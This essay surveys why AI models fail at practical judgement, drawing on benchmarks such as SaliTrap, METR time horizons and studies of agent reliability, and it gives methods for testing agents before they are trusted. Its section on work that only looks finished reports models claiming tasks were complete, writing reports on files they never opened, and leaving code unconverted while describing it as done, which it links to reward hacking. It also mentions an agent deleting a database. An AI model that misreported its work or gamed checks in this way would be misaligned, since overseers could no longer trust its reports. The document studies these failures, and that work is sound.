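SaliTrap, the benchmark introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tests this with 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. Each asks for a plan or a calculation and includes numbers that make it look like an ordinary problem. The obstacle is one of four kinds:

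- The tool can't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The setting is wrong, such as a petrol station for refuelling a battery-electric car.
- Time or biology rules it out, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A rule excludes a substitute, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes.

To pass, a model has to point out the obstacle and not supply a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested but passed only 54.8% of the time. Eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

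These scores are weak evidence of everyday failure rates, because the researchers selected requests that caused failures. A strong reasoning model tried each draft. If the model failed and the draft sounded natural, the draft could go into the benchmark. If the model passed, another model rewrote the draft to hide the obstacle better. The researchers kept the five best versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 requests may cover only about 229 different situations.

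Many responses mentioned the obstacle and then gave the user a plan anyway. The last column of this table is an estimate from the published rates.

| Model | Refused the impossible task | Noticed the obstacle but complied | Complied, as a share of all responses that noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 56% |
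| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 58% |

The paper gives a more dramatic figure for GLM-5.1, which it says complies 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap. But that calculation leaves out the 27.1% of responses that noticed the obstacle and refused. It counts only the 44.0% that complied and the roughly 7% that noticed after first focusing on the numbers. Including the refusals lowers the share to 44.0/(44.0 + 7.0 + 27.1), or 56%.

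That is still a lot of compliance, and complying is a different failure from overlooking the obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro came tenth of the 12 models here, although it was the most selective on CORE-100. In CORE-100 a model chooses between two options, whereas in SaliTrap it has to tell the user that the request makes no sense. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a tendency to avoid contradicting people, much like the tendency to please them that cost Claudius money.

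Models also refused less often when a request contained more numbers. This fits the distance experiments, in which a prominent cue often outweighed the unstated condition. But requests with more numbers may be more complicated in other ways.

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers revisited responses in which four models had noticed the obstacle but complied. They asked again in three ways: with a hint to consider whether the task was feasible, with the obstacle stated outright, and as a factual question without the task. All four models gave a sound refusal more than 90% of the time when told the obstacle or asked the factual question. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 also did so with only the hint.

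The researchers conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge the models have, but their test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The responses had already mentioned the obstacle, so there was little doubt that the models knew about it, and stating it outright gives away the answer. The researchers didn't repeat the test with responses that never mentioned a problem, where the models may have lacked the knowledge or not used it.

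A standing instruction to check whether a request is feasible before answering raised the pass rate of both models that received it. An open-ended instruction helped more than an instruction that required an explicit verdict before the answer, perhaps because models wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. But SaliTrap contains only impossible requests, so it can't show whether the instruction also makes models refuse sensible ones, as similar prompts did with everyday questions.

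Unused knowledge best explains failures that a model corrects as soon as someone points out the problem, as Claude did with MenuGen's email addresses. It explains machining failures less convincingly, because much of the relevant knowledge may never have been in the training text. It also does not explain why a model would fail to use what it knows.

### Training on tasks a program can score

Karpathy argues that models are good at what they have been able to practise. He gives three conditions for practice in a November 2025 passage quoted by Willison (2025): the model can restart the task, it can make many attempts efficiently, and something can reward a good attempt. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A month later, in another passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy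 described this as the major new stage of training in 2025, with mathematics and code puzzles as examples.

Karpathy added another condition at an investor's conference on 20 April (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He said that strong performance depends on a task being "verifiable" and on whether "labs care" (edited transcript in Karpathy, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to the training set, while others saw it as a general gain in ability.

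This account predicts that models will be strong at valuable tasks that can be scored automatically, weaker at other tasks, and suddenly better wherever a developer adds the right training. The contrast between their performance on competition mathematics and on the car wash question fits this prediction. Software fits less well, because programs can run and test code automatically, yet models still make poor design choices.

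The likely reason is that tests check only part of the work. Suppose a new feature has ten requirements and the tests cover seven. A patch that meets all ten gets the same score as one that meets only those seven, so training on that score does not favour the better patch. If the worse patch is easier to write, the model will produce it more often, and training will reinforce it each time it passes. MenuGen's payment code passed this kind of check whenever a customer's two email addresses matched. METR's maintainers, who could see the other requirements, would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

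Karpathy has a similar explanation for the bloated code he complains about. He suspects that training includes no reward for taste, or not a good enough one. He repeatedly asked models to simplify microGPT, a small program that trains a language model, and they couldn't.

On this view, an agent can show both skill and poor judgement within a single task, such as a programming job where it does the scored part excellently and is careless about the rest. OpenAI's experience with destructive actions supports this. After OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a user's edits alone, the model got better at doing so but worse at protecting those edits while cleaning up after a long task.

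The weakness of this account is that it relies heavily on "labs care" to explain failures. Car wash questions have clear answers, and a developer could easily write thousands of them. A vending machine simulation ends with a bank balance, which is easy to score. Karpathy can reply that developers had other priorities, and he may be right. But outsiders rarely know what a developer trained a model on, so they can explain almost any failure this way after the fact. The account would be easier to test if developers first disclosed which tasks they had trained for and others then measured the results.

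Karpathy also thinks people can make almost anything checkable to some extent. For writing, he suggests using a panel of language models as judges, which would work only if the models judged writing well.

### Grading worse than solving

In a mathematics experiment by Sun and colleagues, models solved problems much better than they graded flawed solutions, whereas people generally judge answers better than they produce them. This suggests that models may miss many of their own bad choices when they review them.

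To stop models from grading a solution by its final answer, the researchers took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with circular assertions. The models then graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

| Solution to grade | Graded correctly |
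|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | At least 90.5% for every model |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | At least 97.4% for every model |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 25.2% for o1, 51.6% for GPT-5, 83.4% for Claude Fable 5 |

The first two rows show that the models understood the grading task. They had trouble when a solution reached the right answer through bad reasoning. They usually detected circular arguments, but all of them did poorly when a step was missing. The 195 human volunteers were also close to chance on missing steps, so some of those errors may reflect disagreement about how much detail a solution needs. People spent less time grading than solving, while models wrote more reasoning when grading these flawed solutions than when solving problems.

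Even GPT-6 Astra, a current leading model, made questionable grading decisions. One problem asked how many of 60 toy vehicles were trucks if there were twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declared that the answer was 20. Astra gave it full marks. The researchers say Astra credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. However, the solution does say that 20 and its double make 60, so the grade is more defensible than they suggest.

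Sun and colleagues then studied the internal activity of four open-weight models to see whether the right answer was causing the leniency. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a model had just read sound or flawed reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier was right about 89% of the time on solutions that the model graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model wrongly accepted. As the model reasoned about those flawed solutions, its internal activity became more like its activity on sound ones.

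This casts some doubt on the idea that the model recognised the flaw but ignored it. If it had, the classifier might have picked up some sign of that. It found nothing usable, though a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated way.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the internal activity produced by the right answer with activity produced by a wrong one. This reversed the models' verdicts in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The answer clearly influences the grade, but this is partly good grading, because a wrong answer is a sound reason to reject a solution.

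Sun and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from training that rewards correct final answers, though they didn't test this. If they're right, the gap is a result of the kind of practice Karpathy describes. They also note that Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than other models, so some developers may have already found a remedy.

Poor grading could explain why models didn't improve their machining plans by reviewing them, or why one agent approves another's bad decision. It doesn't explain why an agent would delete a database without reviewing anything. The results also come only from mathematics. Most practical choices have no single right answer for a grader to recognise, so the same bias may be weaker for them or take another form.

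### Context a colleague would have

Some choices look foolish only to people who know more than the model did. An employee remembers last month's mistake and knows which customer is about to leave, but a model has only its training and the text and tools available for the job. If missing context is the cause, supplying the missing facts should fix the problem, and a capable outsider with only the model's original information should fail too.

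Supplying the facts is the easier test, but it is informative only when the model still fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking to the car wash even when the prompt gave the car's location, so the missing location wasn't the whole problem. If a model succeeds after being told that the car has to be at the car wash, it may have lacked that fact or had it and not used it.

Comparing the model with an outsider avoids this difficulty. By that standard, missing context explains why models in the university database test ignored the limit of five students, but not why they failed to check for duplicate IDs.

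The deciding fact is often missing from the request but easy to find, as it was at PocketOS. A tester could recreate this by putting the fact in a file the model can open but the request doesn't mention, then checking whether the model looks for it, or asks, before doing something irreversible.

Missing context also explains the shop failures caused by missing records. But better records can't help much when the question already contains the deciding fact, as it did in SaliTrap.

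### Work that only looks finished

More worryingly, models may not really be trying to do the job well. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026. He draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He writes that they often skip the harder parts of a large task, claim to have finished and play down anything that went wrong. He thinks they have learned to make their work look successful, especially where success is hard to check.

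In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a style of code that lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, and reported that the job was done.

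*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) includes a similar story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It returned a full report on all 80 but had opened only 11. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that such "laziness" is a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes the easiest route to apparent success despite its instructions.

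The same behaviour can also come from inability. A model may report that a long job is finished because it has lost track of what remains, and a model that can't recognise bad work can't warn anyone about it. Greenblatt accepts that he often can't tell which problem he is seeing. He also uses models for unusually hard tasks, often with little supervision, so his experience isn't typical. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 did, but he thinks this is mostly because it can take in more text at once. That suggests a practical limit caused at least some of the behaviour.

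Product changes can have the same effect. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, says that human graders in training preferred long answers because they looked thorough. Developers then pushed for shorter ones to save money, and models can respond by doing less than the user asked.

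The best evidence for Greenblatt's view is that when models misreport the quality of their work, they mostly report it as better than it is. If they were simply bad at judging their work, they would sometimes report that a good result was poor, but he almost never sees a model say that it may have done a bad job. The parts that the models skipped also tended to be hard for a program to check. The model's admission about the async conversion is weaker evidence, because his question may have prompted it to compare its work with the request for the first time.

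A controlled test could give a model equally hard tasks and vary only whether it expects someone to check its work. Worse work when it expects no check would support Greenblatt's explanation, while similar work in both cases would point to inability. His post reports observations from his own use and doesn't include such a comparison.

"Not trying" can also suggest more planning than Greenblatt means. He doubts that these models are deliberately sabotaging anything, and blames training in which the graders of hard-to-check tasks reward work that merely looks good. This is close to Karpathy's explanation. Training doesn't reward a model for learning the parts of a job that the tests ignore, and when a grader is easy to impress, the model learns to impress the grader.

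Greenblatt's explanation fits false reports of finished work, such as the one about the unopened files, but not the car wash question so well, because advising someone to leave the car at home doesn't look good to anyone who notices the mistake.

### Two research projects as a test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, recorded enough detail to test these explanations against each other. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables meets data unlike what it has seen before. The agent had six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on model use, along with computing power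 for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, with human help only on logistical matters such as credentials and a bug in the surrounding software. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

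The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. Both agents started with ideas similar to the original authors', then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind would work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

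| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused knowledge | AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats | The agents may not have known what to do instead |
| Training on checkable tasks | Code that runs or crashes went well, while choosing convincing evidence went badly | Both papers exceeded a page limit that is easy to check |
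| Grading worse than solving | The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer | The agents' own review process never accepted either paper |
| Missing context | Unpublished experience of what reviewers expect might have helped | The agents could see their budgets, deadlines and rules but still misused them |
| Not trying | Both runs left more than half of the model budget unspent | The agents gave up attractive claims when the results didn't support them |

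Training on checkable tasks fits the overall pattern best, because the agents succeeded on work that a computer could check immediately. The page limit is a small exception. The agents could have checked it with a single command but, as with other easy checks, they didn't.

The agents' honest reports count against a simple version of Greenblatt's argument. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. At the original deadline, the agents reported that their own review had rated the drafts as weak rejections. Some collaborators on the study still thought that settling early for a negative result resembled reward hacking, since it lets an agent finish without solving the problem.

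The reviews also seem to contradict the mathematics experiment, where models were too generous. One possible reason is that a research paper has no known right answer that could make the grader more lenient. Another is that the AI reviewer would have rejected any paper, which the study can't rule out because both papers were bad.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding tool, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend only on Claude or the software around it. There was no human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and a good researcher with six days might also have written a paper that NeurIPS would reject. But that researcher would probably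 have used the remaining time and money to answer the reviewers' main objection.

### A lasting limit or a gap in training

Researchers disagree about whether more training will remove these failures. Song and colleagues call some of them fundamental, meaning that they come from how language models are built and trained and affect many kinds of task. In one example from their survey, models stick to a learned pattern when the situation requires something else. Recommending a walk to the car wash seems to fit this description. The causes they list include an attention mechanism that spreads its focus too thinly on complex tasks, training that rewards predicting the next piece of text, and learning from text without acting in the physical world. They add that when developers reduce a bias in one setting, it often reappears in another.

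Karpathy disagrees. He sees nothing fundamental that prevents models from developing better taste in code, and says the labs just haven't done it yet.

Greenblatt's position is between these. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

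The survey's word "fundamental" makes the disagreement sound sharper than it is. Song and colleagues use it for failures that come from training as well as design, and they list further training among the possible remedies, so a fundamental failure could still be fixed. Much of their evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4. Claude Fable 5 graded the flawed mathematics solutions far more accurately than o1 did, which would be surprising if models' ability to grade had a fixed limit.

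A model can still improve on one test without improving more broadly, as GPT-5.3-Codex did. Results on new questions are more informative, and those from CORE-100 partly support Karpathy's view. Several models rarely missed a required condition, although all ten applied conditions too often.

There is much less evidence of improvement on work like the two research projects, where no program can check whether the result is good. By Karpathy's own account, training needs a dependable score to reward, which is a reason to expect slower progress on such work. His optimism therefore depends on developers finding better ways to score it, and Greenblatt expects that to be the hard part.

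## Testing a model and deciding what to leave to it

Researchers disagree about how soon these failures will go away, but anyone who wants to hand a decision to a model can measure how often it gets that decision wrong today. Suppose a company is considering using an agent to tidy its cloud storage by renaming folders, moving files and deleting unused storage volumes. Before the agent starts, the company has to decide which of these actions need a person's approval.

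### Building the test

The tester should begin by listing the decisions in the job, which are usually far fewer than the actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes but changed only two things outside its own workings. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. In the storage job, the list should include every deletion but can leave out opening a folder, which is harmless. The tester also notes, beside each decision, the facts that would change the right choice. For a deletion, these include whether a live system still uses the volume and whether another copy of the data exists.

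The tester then writes two cases for each of these facts. In one, a settings file shows that the company's online shop still reads from the volume. In the other, the file names a different volume and nothing else changes. The agent should keep the volume in the first case and delete it in the second. Together, the two cases measure selectivity, so an agent that never deletes anything can't score well.

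Good pairs are hard to write. When Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from HOB, their first benchmark, only four met the standard they later set for CORE-100, which allows the two versions to differ in length by at most two words. They also decided on the right answers before any model saw the questions. This is useful because, after a model fails, it is tempting to decide that the case was unfair.

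The tester then runs every case several times, each time from a fresh copy of the system, because one good answer may be luck. In CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in at least six of seven runs on 95% of the question versions, while Llama 4 Scout did so on 79%.

Testers should also vary the wording of a request. One employee might ask the agent to "remove unused volumes" and another to "delete any volume we no longer use", and the agent should do the same thing for both. "Free up some space" is not a fair rewording, because it could justify deleting other things.

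Finally, the tester scores what the agent did and, separately, how it explained itself. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) shows how to score actions automatically. Its agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, so the agent can phrase its replies in any way. But an agent can reach that state improperly, for example by processing a return without asking for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires. The tester therefore also needs the log of actions. In the storage test, the log would show whether the agent opened the settings file before it deleted anything.

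An agent's explanation helps to interpret a correct action. An agent that keeps the right volume because its name sounds important will probably fail when a live volume has a dull name. However, a good explanation should never raise the score for a bad action.

### One success in k tries, or success in all k

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a check can identify a successful attempt, such as code with thorough tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. It suits refunds and deletions, where every attempt has consequences.

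If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The tester then averages over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs and k is 5. Any five runs include at least four successes, so pass@5 is 100%. But only half of the possible sets of five leave out the failed run, so pass^5 is 50%. The same ten runs can look perfect or mediocre, depending on which measure a developer reports.

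In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same task eight times in a row (pass^8) was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, that figure would have been only 2% (0.61⁸). It was higher because GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and nearly always failed others. A company can avoid giving a model the kinds of request it always fails, but it can't avoid random failures this way.

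### What a clean record proves

An agent that is right 99% of the time sounds dependable, but long jobs contain many actions. If the job needs 100 correct actions and errors are independent, the chance of getting through without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

To have a 90% chance, the agent would need to be right about 99.9% of the time on each action.

A short test can't establish a rate like that. An agent that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)³⁰ chance of passing 30 independent runs. That chance is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so 30 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same limit.

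| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The table's figures apply only if every run is independent and resembles the real work. Repeats of one case are not independent, because they share whatever makes that case easy or hard. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company tests ten cases three times each, and each case always turns out the same way, the 30 runs are no more informative than ten. Even if none of them failed, the company could not then rule out a failure rate of 26%. Adding cases is therefore usually more useful than repeating them.

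Errors within a job are often connected. Suppose an agent deletes 100 files because it believes their folder is a test copy, and this belief has a 99% chance of being right. The agent then has a 99% chance of making no mistakes and a 1% chance of wrongly deleting all 100 files. If each deletion instead had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of making no mistakes would be 37%. The average is one wrong deletion per job in both cases. For a business that can survive losing one file but not all of them, the connected errors are much worse.

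Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In experiments described in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), this happened to models that did not reason before answering, while Qwen3, when it did reason, stayed fairly stable up to its hundredth turn. Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure generally rises or falls during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that it rises, while Toby Ord argues in a February 2026 blog post that it falls. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), repeated runs can settle the question for a given agent, but curves of success against task length can't. A tester should therefore include some full-length jobs and record where each one goes wrong, because multiplying up the score from short tasks could overestimate or underestimate success on long ones.

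### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure how demanding a task a model can handle is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on each task, has an agent try it six times, and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives the agent a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Both measure how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work unattended.

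The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as about 20 minutes at 80% and 55 minutes at 50%. The latest model with a usable 80% figure appears to be Claude Mythos Preview, at three hours and six minutes in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source that refers readers to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at least five times as long, but warns that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

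On METR's curve, if a model's 50% horizon is 16 hours, cutting the task length to about a fifth, or roughly three hours, raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. Each further cut to about a fifth multiplies the odds by four again.

| Task length for a skilled person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1:1 | 50% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 4:1 | 80% |
| 36 minutes | 16:1 | 94% |
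| 7 minutes | 64:1 | 98.5% |

The last two rows are extrapolated, and METR does not publish such figures. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Critics doubt even the 80% figures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites Jonas Moss, who argues that they are wrong by an order of magnitude, and Pranay Mahendrakar, who argues that assumptions about how failures arise barely affect the 50% trend but affect every forecast of high reliability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds a kink in the relationship between task length and success at 2 to 30 minutes, and a different model that predicts success better overall. Given these doubts, anyone who needs 99% reliability has to test for it directly.

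Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats this as an important limitation. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also compares agents with newcomers to a project, who take longer than an experienced employee would.

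The main limitation of METR's tasks for judging practical decisions is that they are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program. They leave little unstated, so a model could have a long time horizon and still overlook that a volume is live. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone assesses their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

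### A study of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use 12 measures in four groups to assess things that an average success rate doesn't show. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The two benchmarks were τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. Each agent tried every task five times, then faced reworded tasks, simulated tool faults and changes in data layout.

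| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and rewordings |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
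| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

A task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is how often the agent succeeds at it. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Because constant failure scores as high as constant success, the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

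Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, so testing should include reworded requests.

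Recent models, especially Claude models, state confidence levels that match their success rates better than earlier models did. But this is not enough to tell a person which work to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them matches perfectly, but it reports the same confidence for its failures as for its successes. The ability to separate successes from failures improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

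Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score can hide them too. It multiplies the frequency of breaches by their severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that wiped a database in one task out of 100 and broke no rules in the other 99 would score 0.99.

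The slow progress is partly due to the choice of measures. The overall score penalises an agent for taking different routes to the same correct result, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to a customer. The study also used only one surrounding program per benchmark and relied on a language model to identify breaches. But the low consistency of results doesn't depend on how the overall score treats different routes, and consistency of results is the measure that matters most to someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

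The study also shows why testers should check their answer key. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on these, and the agents looked less overconfident, because a confident correct answer counts as overconfidence when the key is wrong.

### Whether common-sense tests predict anything else

To avoid this work, a company might choose the model with the best score on a published test of common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether such scores predict results on other tasks that call for unstated knowledge. They gave 23 open-weight models four well-known common-sense tests and revised versions of each. In one test, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The models then did eight other tasks, including recognising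 sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of a character's false beliefs.

The common-sense scores were useful mainly for predicting performance on two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events is plausible. Models with better common-sense scores did worse at working out what a speaker implies, by one of the two measures. On average, a model's rank on a common-sense test differed from its rank on another task by six places out of 23, and the top three on the two lists typically had only about one model in common. Tests that researchers had revised to remove known flaws predicted performance no better than the originals.

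Some of the remaining connection may reflect general ability. When Gevers and Daelemans allowed for a model's size, its family and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real one. When they used five families of models to predict the results of a sixth, common-sense scores helped explain almost half of the variation on the two best-predicted tasks, while size and the other scores explained almost none.

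These findings don't show that common-sense tests are worthless, and they may not apply to the strongest current models. The models tested came from older families and had at most 72 billion parameters, and some tasks had only a few dozen questions. The researchers measured which answer a model gave the highest probability instead of letting it write one, and none of the tasks involved taking actions. But common-sense scores often failed to predict results even on other language tasks, so anyone who wants to use one to choose an agent would need to show that it predicts how well agents perform.

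### Deciding without seeing the weak spots

The economic model by Gans, with its bridge of unequal spans, also covers the decision whether to use a model at all. A user gains from a good answer and loses in proportion to the expected squared error. The value of using the model on task x is

U(x) = 1 − σ²(x)/q,

where σ²(x) is the expected squared error on that task and q is the error at which the model is worth no more than doing without it. When mistakes are costly or hard to check, q is small.

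On the bridge, suppose a span of X metres is worth 1 − X/6 to the user on average, so the user breaks even at 6 metres. A 2-metre span is then worth 0.67 and an 8-metre span −0.33. As before, 80% of the walk is on the long spans.

| How the user decides | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From a benchmark that counts each span once | 1 − 5/6 | 0.17 |
| Blindly, by crossing every span | 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33 | −0.13 |
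| By crossing only the short spans | 0.2 × 0.67 | 0.13 |

The benchmark makes the model look worth using, but a user who can't tell which tasks are safe to leave to it is better off not using it. A user who can tell gains by giving it only those tasks. The model is the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the user knows.

In the full version, where knowledge has density λ, using the model without seeing the expected error on each task is worth 1 − 1/(3λq) on average. A user who can't see these errors should therefore adopt the model only if 3λq is at least 1. When 3λq equals 1, the model is worth nothing on average to that user, but Gans's formula gives a value of about 0.34 for someone who can see the expected errors. Seeing them becomes less valuable as the model improves, because there are fewer bad tasks to avoid.

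Gans assumes that the user can see the error perfectly, but no current agent's stated confidence is accurate enough for that. Gans's model also averages gains and losses, so many small successes could outweigh an occasional catastrophe that a real business wouldn't survive. The practical lesson is to sort work by features that a person can see beforehand. A company may not know which deletions its agent will get wrong, but it can tell a deletion from a rename and treat the two differently.

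### When to review

The simple rule for an agent's own checks before a deletion also tells a company when a person should review a decision. The expected loss has to exceed the cost:

pL > c.

Here p is the failure rate from the test, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of one review. The table uses invented costs to apply the rule to two decisions in the storage job.

| | Renaming a folder | Deleting a volume for good |
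|---|---|---|
| Loss from a mistake | 20 minutes to find and undo it | 200 hours (12,000 minutes) of lost work |
| Cost of a review | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Review if the failure rate is above | 3/20, or 15% | 10/12,000, or 1 in 1,200 |
| Clean runs needed to show it is lower | 19 | About 3,600 |

Thirty clean runs on varied cases would therefore be enough to let the agent rename folders without review, since they rule out a failure rate of 15%. They are far from enough for the deletion, because a failure rate of 9.5% is still possible, and at that rate an unreviewed deletion would lose the company an average of 19 hours. Reviewing each deletion is much easier than running thousands more tests.

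So far, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. If they catch only a share d, a review saves pdL, so it is worthwhile when

pdL > c,

and the total expected cost of a reviewed decision is c + p(1 − d)L. Suppose the agent gets 1% of deletions wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those. Without review, each deletion costs 120 minutes on average. With review, it costs 10 + 0.01 × 0.3 × 12,000 = 46 minutes.

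Review is clearly better than no review, but having an employee do the whole job may be better still. If an employee can investigate and delete a volume in 25 minutes, and gets it wrong once in 1,000 times, mistakes add an expected 12 minutes, for a total of 37 minutes per deletion. In that case the company should leave this decision to people, even though reviewing the agent's deletions satisfies the simple rule.

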